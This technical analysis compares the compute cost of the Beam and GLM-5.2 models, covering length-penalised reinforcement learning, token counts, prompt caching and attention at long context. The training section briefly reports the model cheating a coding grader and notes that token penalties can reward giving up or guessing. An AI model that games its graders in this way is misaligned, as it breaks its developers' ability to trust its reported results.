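Beam very likely writes fewer tokens than GLM-5.2. Reflection trained Beam to be brief, and GLM-5.2 writes more than other leading open-weight models. But the compute claim holds only if GLM-5.2 writes 1.7 to 2.3 times as many tokens as Beam on reasoning questions. The lower end of that range is plausible when GLM-5.2 runs at its highest reasoning setting, but probably not at the next-highest setting.

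### How Reflection trained Beam to be brief

Reflection used reinforcement learning with a penalty on tokens. The model attempts a task several times, software grades each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the penalty as linear, so each extra token costs the same amount:

reward = correctness − rate × tokens generated

Reflection describes the penalty but doesn't give its rate. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and the penalty is 0.1 points for every 10,000 tokens. Four attempts at one maths problem might score as follows.

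| Attempt | Tokens | Reward | Compared with group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 10,000 | 0.90 | +0.56 |
| Correct, long | 30,000 | 0.70 | +0.36 |
| Wrong, long | 20,000 | −0.20 | −0.54 |
| Wrong, short | 4,000 | −0.04 | −0.38 |

The last column matters most because Reflection used a variant of GRPO, a method that compares each attempt with others at the same task. It makes attempts that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Here it reinforces both correct answers, the short one more strongly.

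If the token penalty is too high, the model can learn to give up, which is the problem Antonoglou described to Marshall. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, the penalty is 0.5 points per 10,000 tokens, and the model has a 30 percent chance of solving a problem if it spends 10,000 tokens on it. A real attempt scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 points on average. Stopping after 100 tokens scores −0.005, so giving up scores higher. The attempt is worth making only if the chance of success is above about 50 percent.

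Even a low penalty per token causes trouble when every attempt in a group fails. At the original rate, failures of 20,000 and 4,000 tokens get rewards of −0.2 and −0.04. The shorter one scores above average, so training makes quick failure more likely. Beam's training could have this problem because it also penalized failed attempts for their length. When a grader caught the model cheating on a coding task, Reflection removed the credit for correctness but kept the length penalty, so the attempt got the same reward as an honest failure of equal length.

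Antonoglou's remedy was a very large amount of reinforcement learning. The example suggests why that could help. If practice raises the chance of success from 30 to 70 percent, the same attempt earns 0.2 points on average even at the harsh rate, so trying scores better than giving up. Beam did improve during training, from reliably solving about 10 percent of its competitive programming problems to about 70 percent.

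But a model has to keep trying for long enough to improve, so the choice of tasks probably mattered too. Reflection filtered out tasks on which all or nearly all attempts failed. It also dropped maths and science questions with guessable answers, such as yes/no and multiple-choice questions. A lucky guess uses very few tokens, so a token penalty favours guessing.

Beam also has an effort setting that controls the budget for each attempt, which Reflection varied from 64 to 512 in its charts. In training, an attempt that used up its budget stopped and earned nothing for correctness. Elsewhere in the technical report, Reflection says it penalised unnecessary tokens "beyond a per-effort budget", which is hard to reconcile with stopping at the budget. The two passages may refer to different limits.

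The training described above was for one of two specialist models, the one for reasoning and agentic work. Reflection trained the other for conversation and safety, with its own penalty on long final answers, because the model that graded its responses tended to rate longer ones higher. Reflection then trained the released Beam to imitate both specialists, so Beam learned to be brief partly by imitation.

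### The training run

The main run used about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs for four weeks, or roughly 7 million GPU-hours. It produced more than 100 million attempts at nearly one million tasks, an average of about 100 per task. Around four fifths of the GPUs generated attempts while the rest updated the model. Reflection believes this was one of the largest reinforcement learning runs by any open lab. According to Marshall, the company used about 1.3 billion sandboxes, the isolated environments in which the model attempts tasks, including those used for evaluations and experiments.

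Beam mainly learned to do more with a similar number of tokens, and the penalty didn't make its answers steadily shorter. Reflection changed the mix of tasks five times, and between changes the median response length varied by at most a third. In the second half of the run it varied by less than 5 percent. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Beam scored higher at similar response lengths than it had before reinforcement learning, and it could match its earlier scores with fewer tokens.

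Beam's DeepSWE score at effort 512 rose from 35 percent about four fifths of the way through the training run to 41 percent at the end. Reflection introduced harder software tasks in between, which may have contributed as much to the gain as longer training did. These results are good evidence that the training worked, but they compare Beam only with earlier versions of itself, so they don't show how many tokens GLM-5.2 would need.

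Research on other models is mixed on whether shorter answers reduce accuracy. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, support Antonoglou's view that they needn't. They used the simplest penalty, cutting off long answers, and attributed the loss of accuracy to inadequate reinforcement learning rather than to the crude penalty. Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025) warn that rewarding short answers tends to weaken a model's ability to reflect on its own reasoning and harm its performance. In *side effects of length penalty in rl*, an experiment on the small model Qwen3-4B, penalizing long correct answers increased laziness and shortcuts but had no critically bad side effects. Beam is more than a hundred times larger, so the result may not apply to it.

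### The published token counts

In an early remark reproduced by 24/7 Wall St., Artificial Analysis said Beam looked unusually token-efficient but gave no token count. The firm had published a count for GLM-5.2 in June, in *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). According to the finding as Willison quotes it, GLM-5.2 averaged 43,000 output tokens per task on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, while other leading open-weight models used 24,000 to 37,000.

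To use three times less compute than GLM-5.2 on those tasks, Beam would have to average about 25,000 tokens. To use four times less, it would have to average about 19,000. Among GLM-5.2's rivals, the model that uses the fewest tokens averages 24,000. If Beam matched that, it would just reach the threefold saving. At 37,000 tokens, it would use only two times less compute than GLM-5.2.

The threefold figure is therefore believable. Beam would need to use about as few tokens as the most concise of the leading open-weight models in June, and Artificial Analysis expected Beam to be among the most token-efficient models it had seen. For the fourfold figure, Beam would need to use about a fifth fewer tokens than any of those leading models. But the index includes much besides reasoning, and these calculations don't measure how many tokens Beam actually used.

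Measuring the token ratio requires a token count for Beam from the same tests. Neither the October post nor Reflection's technical report gives one for the index, and a count from a later version of the index wouldn't be comparable with the 43,000. For version 5, Artificial Analysis added long scientific tasks on a command line and began running CritPt, the physics test, with a tool that executes code. A model that can run a calculation may not need to write it out, so its token count could change a lot even if the model stayed the same.

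### Reasoning settings

GLM-5.2 has two reasoning levels, High and Max, and the choice between them could affect the comparison more than anything else. At Max, it uses nearly 85,000 output tokens per task, according to The Executive Brief's *GLM-5.2 crushes GPT-5.5 on long-horizon coding, costs 1/6th on API*. High uses about half as many and scores only a few points lower. The Max figure is about twice Artificial Analysis's average, probably because the tasks were longer.

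Reflection most likely compared Beam with GLM-5.2 at Max. It took its rivals' scores from outside firms, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Artificial Analysis's main result for GLM-5.2 was at Max. Beam's own results are at effort 512. Two models set to maximum may not be allowed the same amount of reasoning, because each developer sets its own limit.

Matching the models by score instead could change the result. Reflection's technical report has scores for both on four reasoning tests.

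| Test | Beam | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 97.7 | 99.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90.6 | 91.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 36.0 | 40.5 |
| CritPt | 16.3 | 20.9 |

Beam scores lower than GLM-5.2 on all four tests. The gaps are small on the first two, where both models are close to the maximum score, and more than four points on the two harder ones. GLM-5.2 might lose about that much by switching from Max to High. If so, the two models would score about the same on the harder tests with GLM-5.2 writing half as many tokens, and Beam's compute advantage would fall from 3–4 times to 1.5–2 times.

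This correction is rough because the figures for High are general, and the loss on physics problems could be much larger than a few points. Still, the possible error is large enough that a token ratio means little without the accompanying settings and scores.

Lowering Beam's effort setting wouldn't necessarily restore its advantage. On DeepSWE, Beam's score kept rising up to a setting of 512, so a lower one would save tokens but reduce accuracy. On an easier test such as AIME, both models might need much less effort, and the token ratio could shift in either model's favor.

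### Tokenizers

GLM-5.2's vocabulary has 154,880 tokens, according to SemiAnalysis, 2 percent more than Beam's. Because the sizes are so similar, the two models probably don't split text very differently. But vocabularies of equal size can still split code, equations or Chinese text quite differently, depending on the text their developers built them from.

Suppose GLM-5.2 needs 5 percent more tokens than Beam for the same passage. If it used twice as many tokens as Beam overall, its answers would be only about 1.9 times as long. A comparison of how long-winded the models are should use 1.9, but the compute estimate should use 2, because each token takes a pass through the model and a tokenizer that fits more text into each token therefore reduces compute.

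### Long answers and failed attempts

A few very long answers can dominate an average. Suppose both models answer nine questions in 5,000 tokens each. On the tenth question, Beam writes 20,000 tokens and GLM-5.2 writes 120,000. Beam then averages 6,500 tokens and GLM-5.2 averages 16,500, about 2.5 times as many, entirely because of one question. A customer whose questions resemble the first nine would save no tokens by choosing Beam.

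Such extremes are common in practice. In Beam's training run, the median attempt took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2 percent of attempts took more than an hour, and one training step in five included an attempt that lasted over six hours. These times include waiting for tools, but token counts on hard tasks probably have a similar spread.

Output limits also affect the average. GLM-5.2 can write at most 128,000 tokens in a response, while Reflection allowed Beam 256,000 in the tests it ran during training. If GLM-5.2 often reached its limit, that lowered its average, and the token ratio understates Beam's advantage.

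Failed attempts are a bigger problem for the claim. On CritPt, Beam gets about 84 percent of its attempts wrong and GLM-5.2 about 79 percent. Most of the tokens in each model's average therefore probably come from wrong answers, so the token ratio probably largely reflects how many tokens each model uses when it fails. On AIME, both models get more than 97 percent right, so the ratio reflects how many tokens they use to reach a correct answer.

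Beam's training penalized failed attempts less if they were short, which encouraged the model to keep them short. This saves tokens when a problem is beyond the model, but it hurts when a longer attempt would have succeeded. A low average token count on CritPt could reflect either case, and GLM-5.2's higher score suggests that at least some of its extra tokens help it solve problems.

Measuring compute per correct answer partly accounts for this. If GLM-5.2 uses 3.5 times as much compute as Beam per attempt on CritPt, it uses about 2.7 times as much per correct answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same ratio of 3.5 per attempt becomes 3.1 per correct answer.

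### Long agent tasks

The token ratio on reasoning questions may not hold for agent tasks, where a model works in many steps and the number of steps matters as much as the length of each. For example, a coding agent that writes 500 tokens before each command and needs 60 commands to fix a bug would write 30,000 tokens in total. An agent that writes 1,000 tokens before each command, but plans better and needs only 25 commands, would write 25,000.

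It is reasonable to expect Beam to do well, because Reflection trained it on software and command-line tasks as well as maths and science, and applied the budget to each whole attempt, which discouraged needless steps. The improvement on DeepSWE shows Beam became more efficient on at least one kind of agent task.

Reflection's DeepSWE chart doesn't provide the missing ratio, however, because its counts include tokens from tools. Suppose Beam writes 20,000 tokens on a task and GLM-5.2 writes 40,000, and each also receives 60,000 from tools. GLM-5.2 has written twice as much, but the totals are 80,000 for Beam and 100,000 for GLM-5.2, a ratio of only 1.25. A count of written tokens alone would be especially informative on this benchmark because the two models score nearly the same, so no correction for quality is needed.

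## How much does prompt processing change the comparison?

Prompt processing can cut Beam's advantage almost in half. If GLM-5.2 writes twice as many tokens as Beam, Beam uses 3.5 times less compute according to the published estimate. Coding agents read far more than they write, and the figure is closer to two once the calculation includes what they read. Both models have to read the same files, so Beam's shorter answers don't reduce the compute used for reading.

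All the figures below leave out attention, which also takes more work in prefill as the input gets longer.

### Adding the prompt to the estimate

A token takes about the same arithmetic to read as to write, so input tokens can simply join output tokens in Reflection's formula. Let P be the number of input tokens, G the number of tokens Beam generates, and t the token ratio. Beam then processes P + G tokens and GLM-5.2 processes P + tG. With 23 billion and 40 billion active parameters, the comparison becomes:

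Beam's advantage = 40 × (P + tG) / (23 × (P + G))

The table gives the result for a token ratio of 2 and for the two ratios that Reflection's range of three to four implies.

| Length of input | Token ratio 1.7 | Token ratio 2 | Token ratio 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No input | 2.96 | 3.48 | 4.00 |
| Same as Beam's output | 2.35 | 2.61 | 2.87 |
| 10 times Beam's output | 1.85 | 1.90 | 1.94 |
| 100 times Beam's output | 1.75 | 1.76 | 1.76 |

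Suppose both models read a 50,000-token document, and Beam writes 5,000 tokens about it while GLM-5.2 writes 10,000. GLM-5.2 writes twice as much, but it processes only 9 percent more tokens in total (60,000 compared with 55,000). Almost all of Beam's advantage in this case comes from having fewer active parameters, which gives a ratio of 1.74 however long the prompt is.

The same formula can be rearranged to separate the two sources of the advantage:

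Beam's advantage = 1.74 × (1 + (t − 1) / (P/G + 1))

Beam's smaller size accounts for a factor of 1.74 in the claimed saving, and its shorter outputs account for the rest. The saving from shorter outputs shrinks as the input gets longer, because both models also have to process the input. If GLM-5.2 writes twice as many tokens as Beam, the extra tokens it processes in total, as a percentage of Beam's total, are 100 divided by P/G + 1, where P is the input length and G is the length of Beam's output. That is 50 percent when the input is as long as Beam's output, 9 percent when it is 10 times as long, and 1 percent when it is 100 times as long.

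Beam's compute advantage can fall below threefold, the bottom of Reflection's range, even when the prompt is shorter than Beam's output. If GLM-5.2 writes twice as many tokens as Beam, this happens once the prompt is longer than 38 percent of Beam's output. If GLM-5.2 writes 2.3 times as many, the ratio at which the published estimate gives a fourfold advantage, it happens once the prompt is longer than about 80 percent of Beam's output. With a prompt 10 times as long as Beam's output, GLM-5.2 would have to write nine times as many tokens as Beam to use three times as much compute.

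With very long prompts, differences between the tokenizers could affect the compute ratio more than the length of the answers does. If GLM-5.2's tokenizer split a codebase into 5 percent more tokens than Beam's, the ratio would rise from 1.74 to 1.83. When the input is 100 times as long as Beam's output, doubling GLM-5.2's output raises the ratio only to 1.76.

Leaving out prompt processing hardly matters for short reasoning questions, but many tests now involve tools or long documents. Tests in which a model uses tools make up 70 percent of version 5 of Artificial Analysis' index, questions about long PDF files make up 5 percent, and plain questions without tools or documents make up the remaining 25 percent, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

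Even a simple hardware benchmark can have a lot of input. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* compares chips on single requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. If Beam wrote those 1,000 tokens and GLM-5.2 wrote 2,000, GLM-5.2 would need 1.93 times as much compute as Beam.

Long prompts also make the comparison with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worse for Beam. Beam needs about 1.4 times as much compute as the DeepSeek model for each token it writes, but 2.9 times as much for each token it reads, because the DeepSeek model uses half as many active parameters to read a token as to write one.

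### How prompt caching works

A coding agent calls the model many times to finish one task. After each turn, the agent's software runs the tool call in the model's output, such as a search or a test run, and adds the result to the context. The next turn starts with all the earlier text plus that result.

Prompt caching saves a server from reprocessing the earlier context in every turn. The server keeps the KV cache from the previous turn, loads it when the next turn arrives, and runs prefill only on the new text.

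Caching works only if the new prompt begins with the same tokens as the old one. A token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it, so changing a line near the top makes the stored results for everything after it unusable. Agents are well suited to caching because they mostly add text at the end, which leaves the earlier results usable.

The stored results take up memory that other users need, so servers eventually delete them. *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026) explains that the server must then recompute them or, if it has kept a copy in slower storage, load that copy. Only recomputing them adds to the arithmetic.

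### A coding session, turn by turn

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a program that rounds invoice totals incorrectly. Beam and GLM-5.2 take the same six turns, but Beam writes 500 tokens per turn while GLM-5.2 writes 1,000. The numbers are invented, though sessions of this length are common.

In the first turn, the model reads its instructions and the bug report, then searches the code for the word "round". It opens the invoice module, opens the tests, and runs them. After reading the error, it edits the code and runs the tests again. In the last turn, it reads the results and reports that the bug is fixed.

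With prompt caching, each turn requires only the new input and the new output.

| Turn | New text | New input tokens | Beam processes | GLM-5.2 processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, tool descriptions, bug report | 10,000 | 10,500 | 11,000 |
| 2 | Search results | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 3 | Invoice module | 6,000 | 6,500 | 7,000 |
| 4 | Tests | 4,000 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| 5 | Error from the failing test | 2,000 | 2,500 | 3,000 |
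| 6 | Test results after the fix | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Total | | 24,000 | 27,000 | 30,000 |

Beam uses 1.24 quadrillion FLOPs for the session and GLM-5.2 uses 2.40 quadrillion, or 1.93 times as much. The published estimate would include only the 3,000 tokens Beam writes and the 6,000 GLM-5.2 writes, which would put the ratio at 3.48. That would leave out 89 percent of Beam's compute and 80 percent of GLM-5.2's.

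Without caching, the models process the whole history again in every turn, including their own earlier output.

| Turn | Beam processes | GLM-5.2 processes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,500 | 11,000 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 13,000 |
| 3 | 18,500 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 23,000 | 25,000 |
| 5 | 25,500 | 28,000 |
| 6 | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 116,500 | 127,000 |

Without caching, Beam uses 5.36 quadrillion FLOPs and GLM-5.2 uses 10.16 quadrillion. Both totals are more than four times as high as before, but the ratio between them only falls from 1.93 to 1.90. The server mostly reprocesses the same mixture of files, tool results and model output, so both totals grow by nearly the same factor.

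Caching therefore greatly changes how much compute a session takes but barely changes the ratio between the models, at least when both take the same number of turns.

### How much do real agents read?

The best public evidence on real use comes from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026). *TraceLab* covers 4,265 sessions from 43 developers using the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. The models took in 54.9 billion input tokens, counting the full context in every turn, and wrote 187 million output tokens, a ratio of 294 to 1.

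The servers had already cached nearly all of that input. Only 2.34 billion input tokens needed prefill, or 12.5 for every output token. In a typical turn, the model had about 119,000 tokens in the cache, read 875 more, and wrote 214.

Peng, Lin and Lee (2026) report figures for GLM-5.2 itself in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*. They followed one developer at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, for two 28-day periods. In the first, the developer used Claude Code with Claude Opus. In the second, the developer used the open-source agent Opencode with GLM-5.1 for the first few days and GLM-5.2 after that, both running on the company's own hardware.

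The next table applies these ratios to Beam and GLM-5.2. It assumes that Beam's input and output are in the measured proportions, and that GLM-5.2 processes the same input but generates twice as much output.

| Workload | Input per output token, whole history | Beam's advantage | Input per output token, after caching | Beam's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Codex, 43 developers | 294 | 1.7 | 12.5 | 1.9 |
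| Claude Opus at Pegatron | 760 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 at Pegatron | 178 | 1.7 | 24 | 1.8 |

GLM wrote the output in the last row, so a model that wrote half as much would have a higher ratio of input to output, but the advantage after caching would still round to 1.8.

Caching is clearly the normal case. In the sessions of Zhu and colleagues, 95.7 percent of input tokens came from the cache. At Pegatron, the share was 99.3 percent for Claude Opus and 86.4 percent for GLM. *TokTier* (2026) cites 94.2 percent for a public set of coding tasks that an agent worked on without human help. Tool results in that set tended to be larger than in interactive use because no one trimmed them.

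Small differences in these percentages still matter because the contexts are so long. At 294 input tokens per output token, each percentage point of cache misses adds about three tokens of prefill per output token. Claude Opus had the longest contexts at Pegatron, but its cache misses were so rare that it needed the least prefill per output token.

Many of the cache misses happen because users take time to reply. After a tool finishes, the agent usually continues within seconds, and 97.5 percent of the input comes from the cache, compared with 84.4 percent after a user's message. Misses start when the gap between turns exceeds five minutes, and after an hour almost nothing is left in the cache. Zhu and colleagues estimate that keeping the cache through these pauses could have avoided up to 46 percent of all prefill.

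If the developer in the invoice example made a second request after lunch, the server might have to process the entire history again. That history is 27,000 tokens long for Beam and 30,000 for GLM-5.2, so GLM-5.2 would need 1.93 times as much compute as Beam for the extra work, the same ratio as in the original session.

Tiwari and colleagues found that the ratio of input to output was about 21 times as high for coding agents as for chatbots when nothing was cached. Someone who asks Beam short questions in a chat window may therefore get most of the advantage in the published estimate, while someone who uses it as a coding agent gets much less.

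### When shorter answers also reduce the input

The table of real workloads is a little unfair to Beam because it assumes that both models process the same amount of input. In an agent session, a model's output becomes part of its input in the next turn, so if GLM-5.2 writes more, it also has more input to process.

Without caching, the files, instructions and tool results in the invoice session add up to 106,000 input tokens over six turns. If those were the only input, Beam's advantage would be 1.79. But each model also processes its own earlier output, which is 7,500 tokens for Beam and 15,000 for GLM-5.2, and this raises the advantage to 1.90.

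This effect could be larger in long sessions. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, about 30 percent of the text added to the context was the model's own output, and the rest was mostly tool results and user messages. If Beam works in these proportions and GLM-5.2 writes twice as much, GLM-5.2's context would grow 30 percent faster, and Beam's advantage would be a factor of about 2.3. If the 30 percent instead applies to GLM-5.2 and Beam writes half as much, the advantage would be a factor of just over 2.0.

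Both figures assume that all output stays in the context. Much of what these models write is reasoning, and an agent can be set up to drop it after each turn. Beam would then gain less from writing shorter reasoning.

Caching doesn't always remove the effect, either. Some servers store the results for the input but discard those for the output, so the model must process its own output again in the next turn. Zhu and colleagues inferred from token counts that Claude models and GPT-5.5 mostly worked this way, while GPT-5.4 mostly kept the results for its output. They suspect that discarding them is simpler for providers that run prefill and decode on separate machines. In the invoice session, discarding them would raise Beam's advantage from 1.93 to 2.06.

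#### The number of turns

The number of turns can change the result much more than the length of each turn. Suppose one model's first fix fails in the invoice session and the model needs two more turns, each with 1,000 tokens of test results and its usual amount of output.

| Turns taken | Beam's advantage with caching | Beam's advantage without caching |
|---|---|---|
| Six by both models | 1.93 | 1.90 |
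| Six by Beam, eight by GLM-5.2 | 2.19 | 2.88 |
| Eight by Beam, six by GLM-5.2 | 1.74 | 1.26 |

With caching, an extra turn takes little compute because the model processes only a few thousand new tokens. Without caching, the model processes the whole history again, which is longest by then. If GLM-5.2 took two extra turns, Beam's advantage would be close to threefold, even though most of the compute would still go to processing the prompt. If Beam took two extra turns, it would lose most of the compute it saves by being smaller.

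The penalty on output tokens in Beam's training might also reduce the input it processes, but only imperfectly, because an agent can take in a lot of input with very little output. For example, it can open a 20,000-token file with a 50-token command or run the same noisy test five times.

A penalty can also increase compute if it makes the model plan too little. An agent that writes 300 fewer tokens of reasoning may read the wrong file and need another turn to find the right one. In the invoice session, reading one unnecessary 6,000-token file would take twice as much compute as generating everything Beam writes.

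The results from Pegatron suggest that GLM-5.2 may not write twice as much in agent work. The developer produced similar amounts of code in the two periods, but GLM wrote only a quarter as many tokens as Claude Opus, although both ran at maximum reasoning effort. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Claude Code, which led the model to write long reasoning and rewrite entire files. The agent software can evidently affect session length as much as the model does.

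Fewer tokens didn't mean less work for the developer. With GLM, 75 percent of the code changes were repairs, compared with 46 percent with Claude Opus. Each repair adds turns and often means rereading the same files. The study changed the model, the agent software and the hardware all at once, so it can't show how much of the difference was due to GLM.

Beam and GLM-5.2 may take different numbers of turns even though their DeepSWE scores are nearly equal. To support its claim for agent work, Reflection would need to publish how many turns each model takes per task and how much text it reads, measured in the same agent software.

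## What happens to the advantage at long context?

Beam's advantage shrinks as context grows, and at about one million tokens Beam needs as much arithmetic per token as GLM-5.2. The published estimate counts only active parameters, so it has GLM-5.2 using 1.74 times as much arithmetic per token as Beam at any length. With attention included, the ratio is about 2.1 at 8,000 tokens and 1.6 at 128,000.

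These figures are calculated from the two models' designs and depend on one assumption about the size of a component in GLM-5.2. They count arithmetic operations and don't measure speed.

### Why attention costs more as the text grows

An attention head compares the current token's query with an earlier token's key by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. If each list has 128 numbers, this takes 128 multiplications and about as many additions, or 256 FLOPs. Adding the earlier token's value to the weighted average takes another 256. A head therefore spends about four FLOPs per number in the list on every earlier token, and for a whole model with ordinary full attention:

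attention FLOPs per token ≈ 4 × layers × heads × head size × context length

The formula ignores the small amount of work needed to turn the comparisons into weights.

Beam has 52 layers with 48 heads of size 128. If every layer used full attention, processing a token would take 1.28 million FLOPs for each token before it. At 36,000 tokens, attention would take 46 billion FLOPs per token, as much as all of Beam's active parameters. At one million tokens, it would take 28 times as much. Beam shares keys and values between heads, but this wouldn't reduce the arithmetic, because each of the 48 heads still computes its own attention scores.

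Prefill is where the growth hurts most, since the model has to do this work for every token in the prompt. The tenth token has nine earlier tokens to compare with and the twentieth has nineteen, so a 10-token prompt takes 45 comparisons per head and a 20-token prompt takes 190. Doubling the prompt roughly quadruples the work. For a prompt of P tokens, the average token has about P/2 tokens before it, so the total is:

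attention FLOPs for the prompt ≈ 2 × layers × heads × head size × P²

No developer who offers a million-token context wants to pay that in every layer. Reflection and Z.ai found different ways around it.

### Beam's attention

Reflection kept full attention in only a few layers. According to Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, 43 of Beam's 52 layers look back 512 tokens and the other nine look back over the whole text. The cost per token is therefore:

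Beam's attention FLOPs ≈ 24,576 × (9 × context length + 43 × 512)

Attending to one earlier token takes 24,576 FLOPs (4 × 48 × 128) in each layer. Once the text is longer than 512 tokens, the local layers add a fixed 0.5 billion FLOPs. The nine global layers add 221,000 FLOPs for each earlier token, about a sixth of what full attention in every layer would add. As a result, attention doesn't use as much compute as the parameters until the text reaches about 205,000 tokens, instead of 36,000 with full attention in every layer.

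The local layers encode each token's position in the text, while the global layers have no position encoding of their own. Beam's design is fairly standard. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes the same arrangement in another American open-weight model, and several other models in Raschka's gallery mix local and global layers in similar proportions.

### GLM-5.2's attention

Every layer of GLM-5.2 can attend to tokens from anywhere in the context, but only to those the indexer has selected, 2,048 at most. The indexer scores each earlier token by comparing a small key for that token with a small query for the new token. It does this in the first layer of each group of four, and the other three layers reuse the selected positions.

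Z.ai calls this reuse IndexShare. The layers share only the list of tokens. Raschka explains that each layer still computes its own queries and attention weights, so it can take different information from the same 2,048 tokens. Sharing makes sense because neighbouring layers tend to select the same tokens. IndexCache, an earlier study that Raschka cites, found that the selections of adjacent layers overlapped by 70 to 100 percent.

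#### What the attention step costs

GLM-5.2 stores its keys and values in compressed form. According to the configuration values SemiAnalysis lists, each token has one list of 512 numbers per layer, plus 64 that encode its position, and all 64 heads share that list. During decode, a server can work on the compressed lists directly. Each head then compares 576 numbers and averages 512, so one selected token takes about 139,000 FLOPs per layer, more than five times as many as in Beam.

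With 2,048 selected tokens in each of 78 layers, the attention step takes 22 billion FLOPs. This adds more than a quarter to the 80 billion that GLM-5.2's parameters need, which is a lot for a short text. But the attention step takes the same amount of compute whether the context has 3,000 tokens or a million.

#### What the indexer costs

The indexer still has to score every earlier token, so its compute grows with context length as full attention's does, but it uses less compute per token. How much less depends on the indexer's size, which the calculation here takes from a similar model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Raschka, that model also selects up to 2,048 tokens, and its indexer has 32 heads of size 128. An indexer of that size uses about 8,200 FLOPs for each earlier token, a third of what one of Beam's global layers uses.

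Dividing 78 layers into groups of four gives 20 indexers, the last serving a partial group. Together they add about 164,000 FLOPs for each earlier token.

#### What "2.9 times" compares

In its launch article, *GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai reports that IndexShare reduces FLOPs per token by 2.9 times at a context of one million tokens. The baseline is probably the same model with a separate indexer in every layer, since that comparison gives nearly the same ratio. GLM-5.2 needs about 266 billion FLOPs per token at that length with its 20 indexers, and would need about 741 billion, or 2.8 times as many, with 78. Counting the attention step on uncompressed keys and values, which takes about half the arithmetic, raises the ratio to 2.9.

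A full-attention baseline would have given a much larger number, somewhere between 20 and 40. The close match also suggests that the borrowed indexer size is about right. An indexer half as large would give a reduction of 2.3, and one twice as large would give 3.2.

The reduction is far smaller in ordinary use. The same calculation gives a factor of 1.5 at 128,000 tokens and 1.04 at 8,000, where the indexer has little to score. Raschka also warns against reading the 2.9-fold reduction as a gain in speed.

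### Compute per token at three lengths

The table gives the arithmetic for writing one token, in billions of FLOPs. GLM-5.2's attention column includes the indexer.

| Context | Beam, attention | Beam, total | GLM-5.2, attention | GLM-5.2, total | Beam's advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 2 | 48 | 24 | 104 | 2.14 |
| 128,000 tokens | 29 | 75 | 43 | 123 | 1.65 |
| 1 million tokens | 222 | 268 | 186 | 266 | 0.99 |

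At short context lengths, attention adds to Beam's advantage because GLM-5.2 already attends to almost its full 2,048 tokens in every layer, while most of Beam's layers attend to at most 512. The advantage falls to 1.74, the ratio of the two models' parameter counts, at about 97,000 tokens and keeps shrinking as the context grows.

Beam's advantage shrinks as the context grows because GLM-5.2 uses less compute to go through the whole text. Beam does this nine times per token, once in each global layer. GLM-5.2 does it 20 times, but each pass takes only a third as much compute, so the total is about a quarter lower. At short context, GLM-5.2 needs much more compute than Beam because it has more active parameters and a compute-heavy attention step. The saving makes up this difference only when the context window is almost full.

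The two models need equal compute at about 970,000 tokens. This estimate is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions because the two lines are nearly parallel by then. If GLM-5.2 has 21 indexers instead of 20, the crossover moves to 1.13 million tokens, just beyond what either model accepts. If the attention step is counted on uncompressed keys and values, the crossover moves down to about 770,000. It is safer to say that the models need about the same compute near the top of their context range than to say that GLM-5.2 needs less than Beam there.

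Nine global layers account for nearly all of Beam's attention compute at one million tokens, and Reflection could reduce the compute they need in a later model. Raschka lists a model derived from MiMo-V2.5 that has 39 local layers and nine sparse layers in place of the original global ones. If each of Beam's nine global layers had an indexer like the one assumed for GLM-5.2, Beam would need about 121 billion FLOPs per token at one million tokens, less than half of what it needs now. This is hypothetical, and a model would need further training to work that way.

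### Reading a long prompt

Beam's compute advantage is somewhat larger when reading a long prompt than when writing at the end of one. Most of the prompt's tokens have much less than the full context before them, so the average token takes about as much compute as one halfway through the prompt.

| Prompt length | Beam, quadrillion FLOPs | GLM-5.2, quadrillion FLOPs | Beam's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
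| 8,000 tokens | 0.38 | 0.80 | 2.11 |
| 128,000 tokens | 7.8 | 14.4 | 1.85 |
| 1 million tokens | 157 | 184 | 1.17 |

Beam never falls behind here, but a 17 percent lead is small enough that a difference between the tokenizers could matter. A server may also unpack GLM-5.2's compressed keys and values during prefill, since it can unpack them once for each token and reuse them many times. That would lower the three advantages to 1.89, 1.66 and 1.10.

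Total compute also grows faster than prompt length for both models. A million-token prompt is 125 times as long as an 8,000-token one, but takes Beam over 400 times as much compute and GLM-5.2 about 230 times as much. Going from half a million tokens to a million triples Beam's compute. Both designs still have quadratic growth, because Beam's global layers and GLM-5.2's indexers process every earlier token for each new one.

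### What this does to whole tasks

The next table combines reading and writing, and again assumes that GLM-5.2 writes twice as many tokens as Beam.

| Task | Published estimate | With the prompt | With the prompt and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics question of 200 tokens, Beam writes 10,000 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Document of 128,000 tokens, Beam writes 5,000 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Agent turn with 119,000 tokens in the cache, 875 new ones, Beam writes 214 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
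| The same turn with 900,000 tokens in the cache | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Codebase of 900,000 tokens, Beam writes 5,000 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

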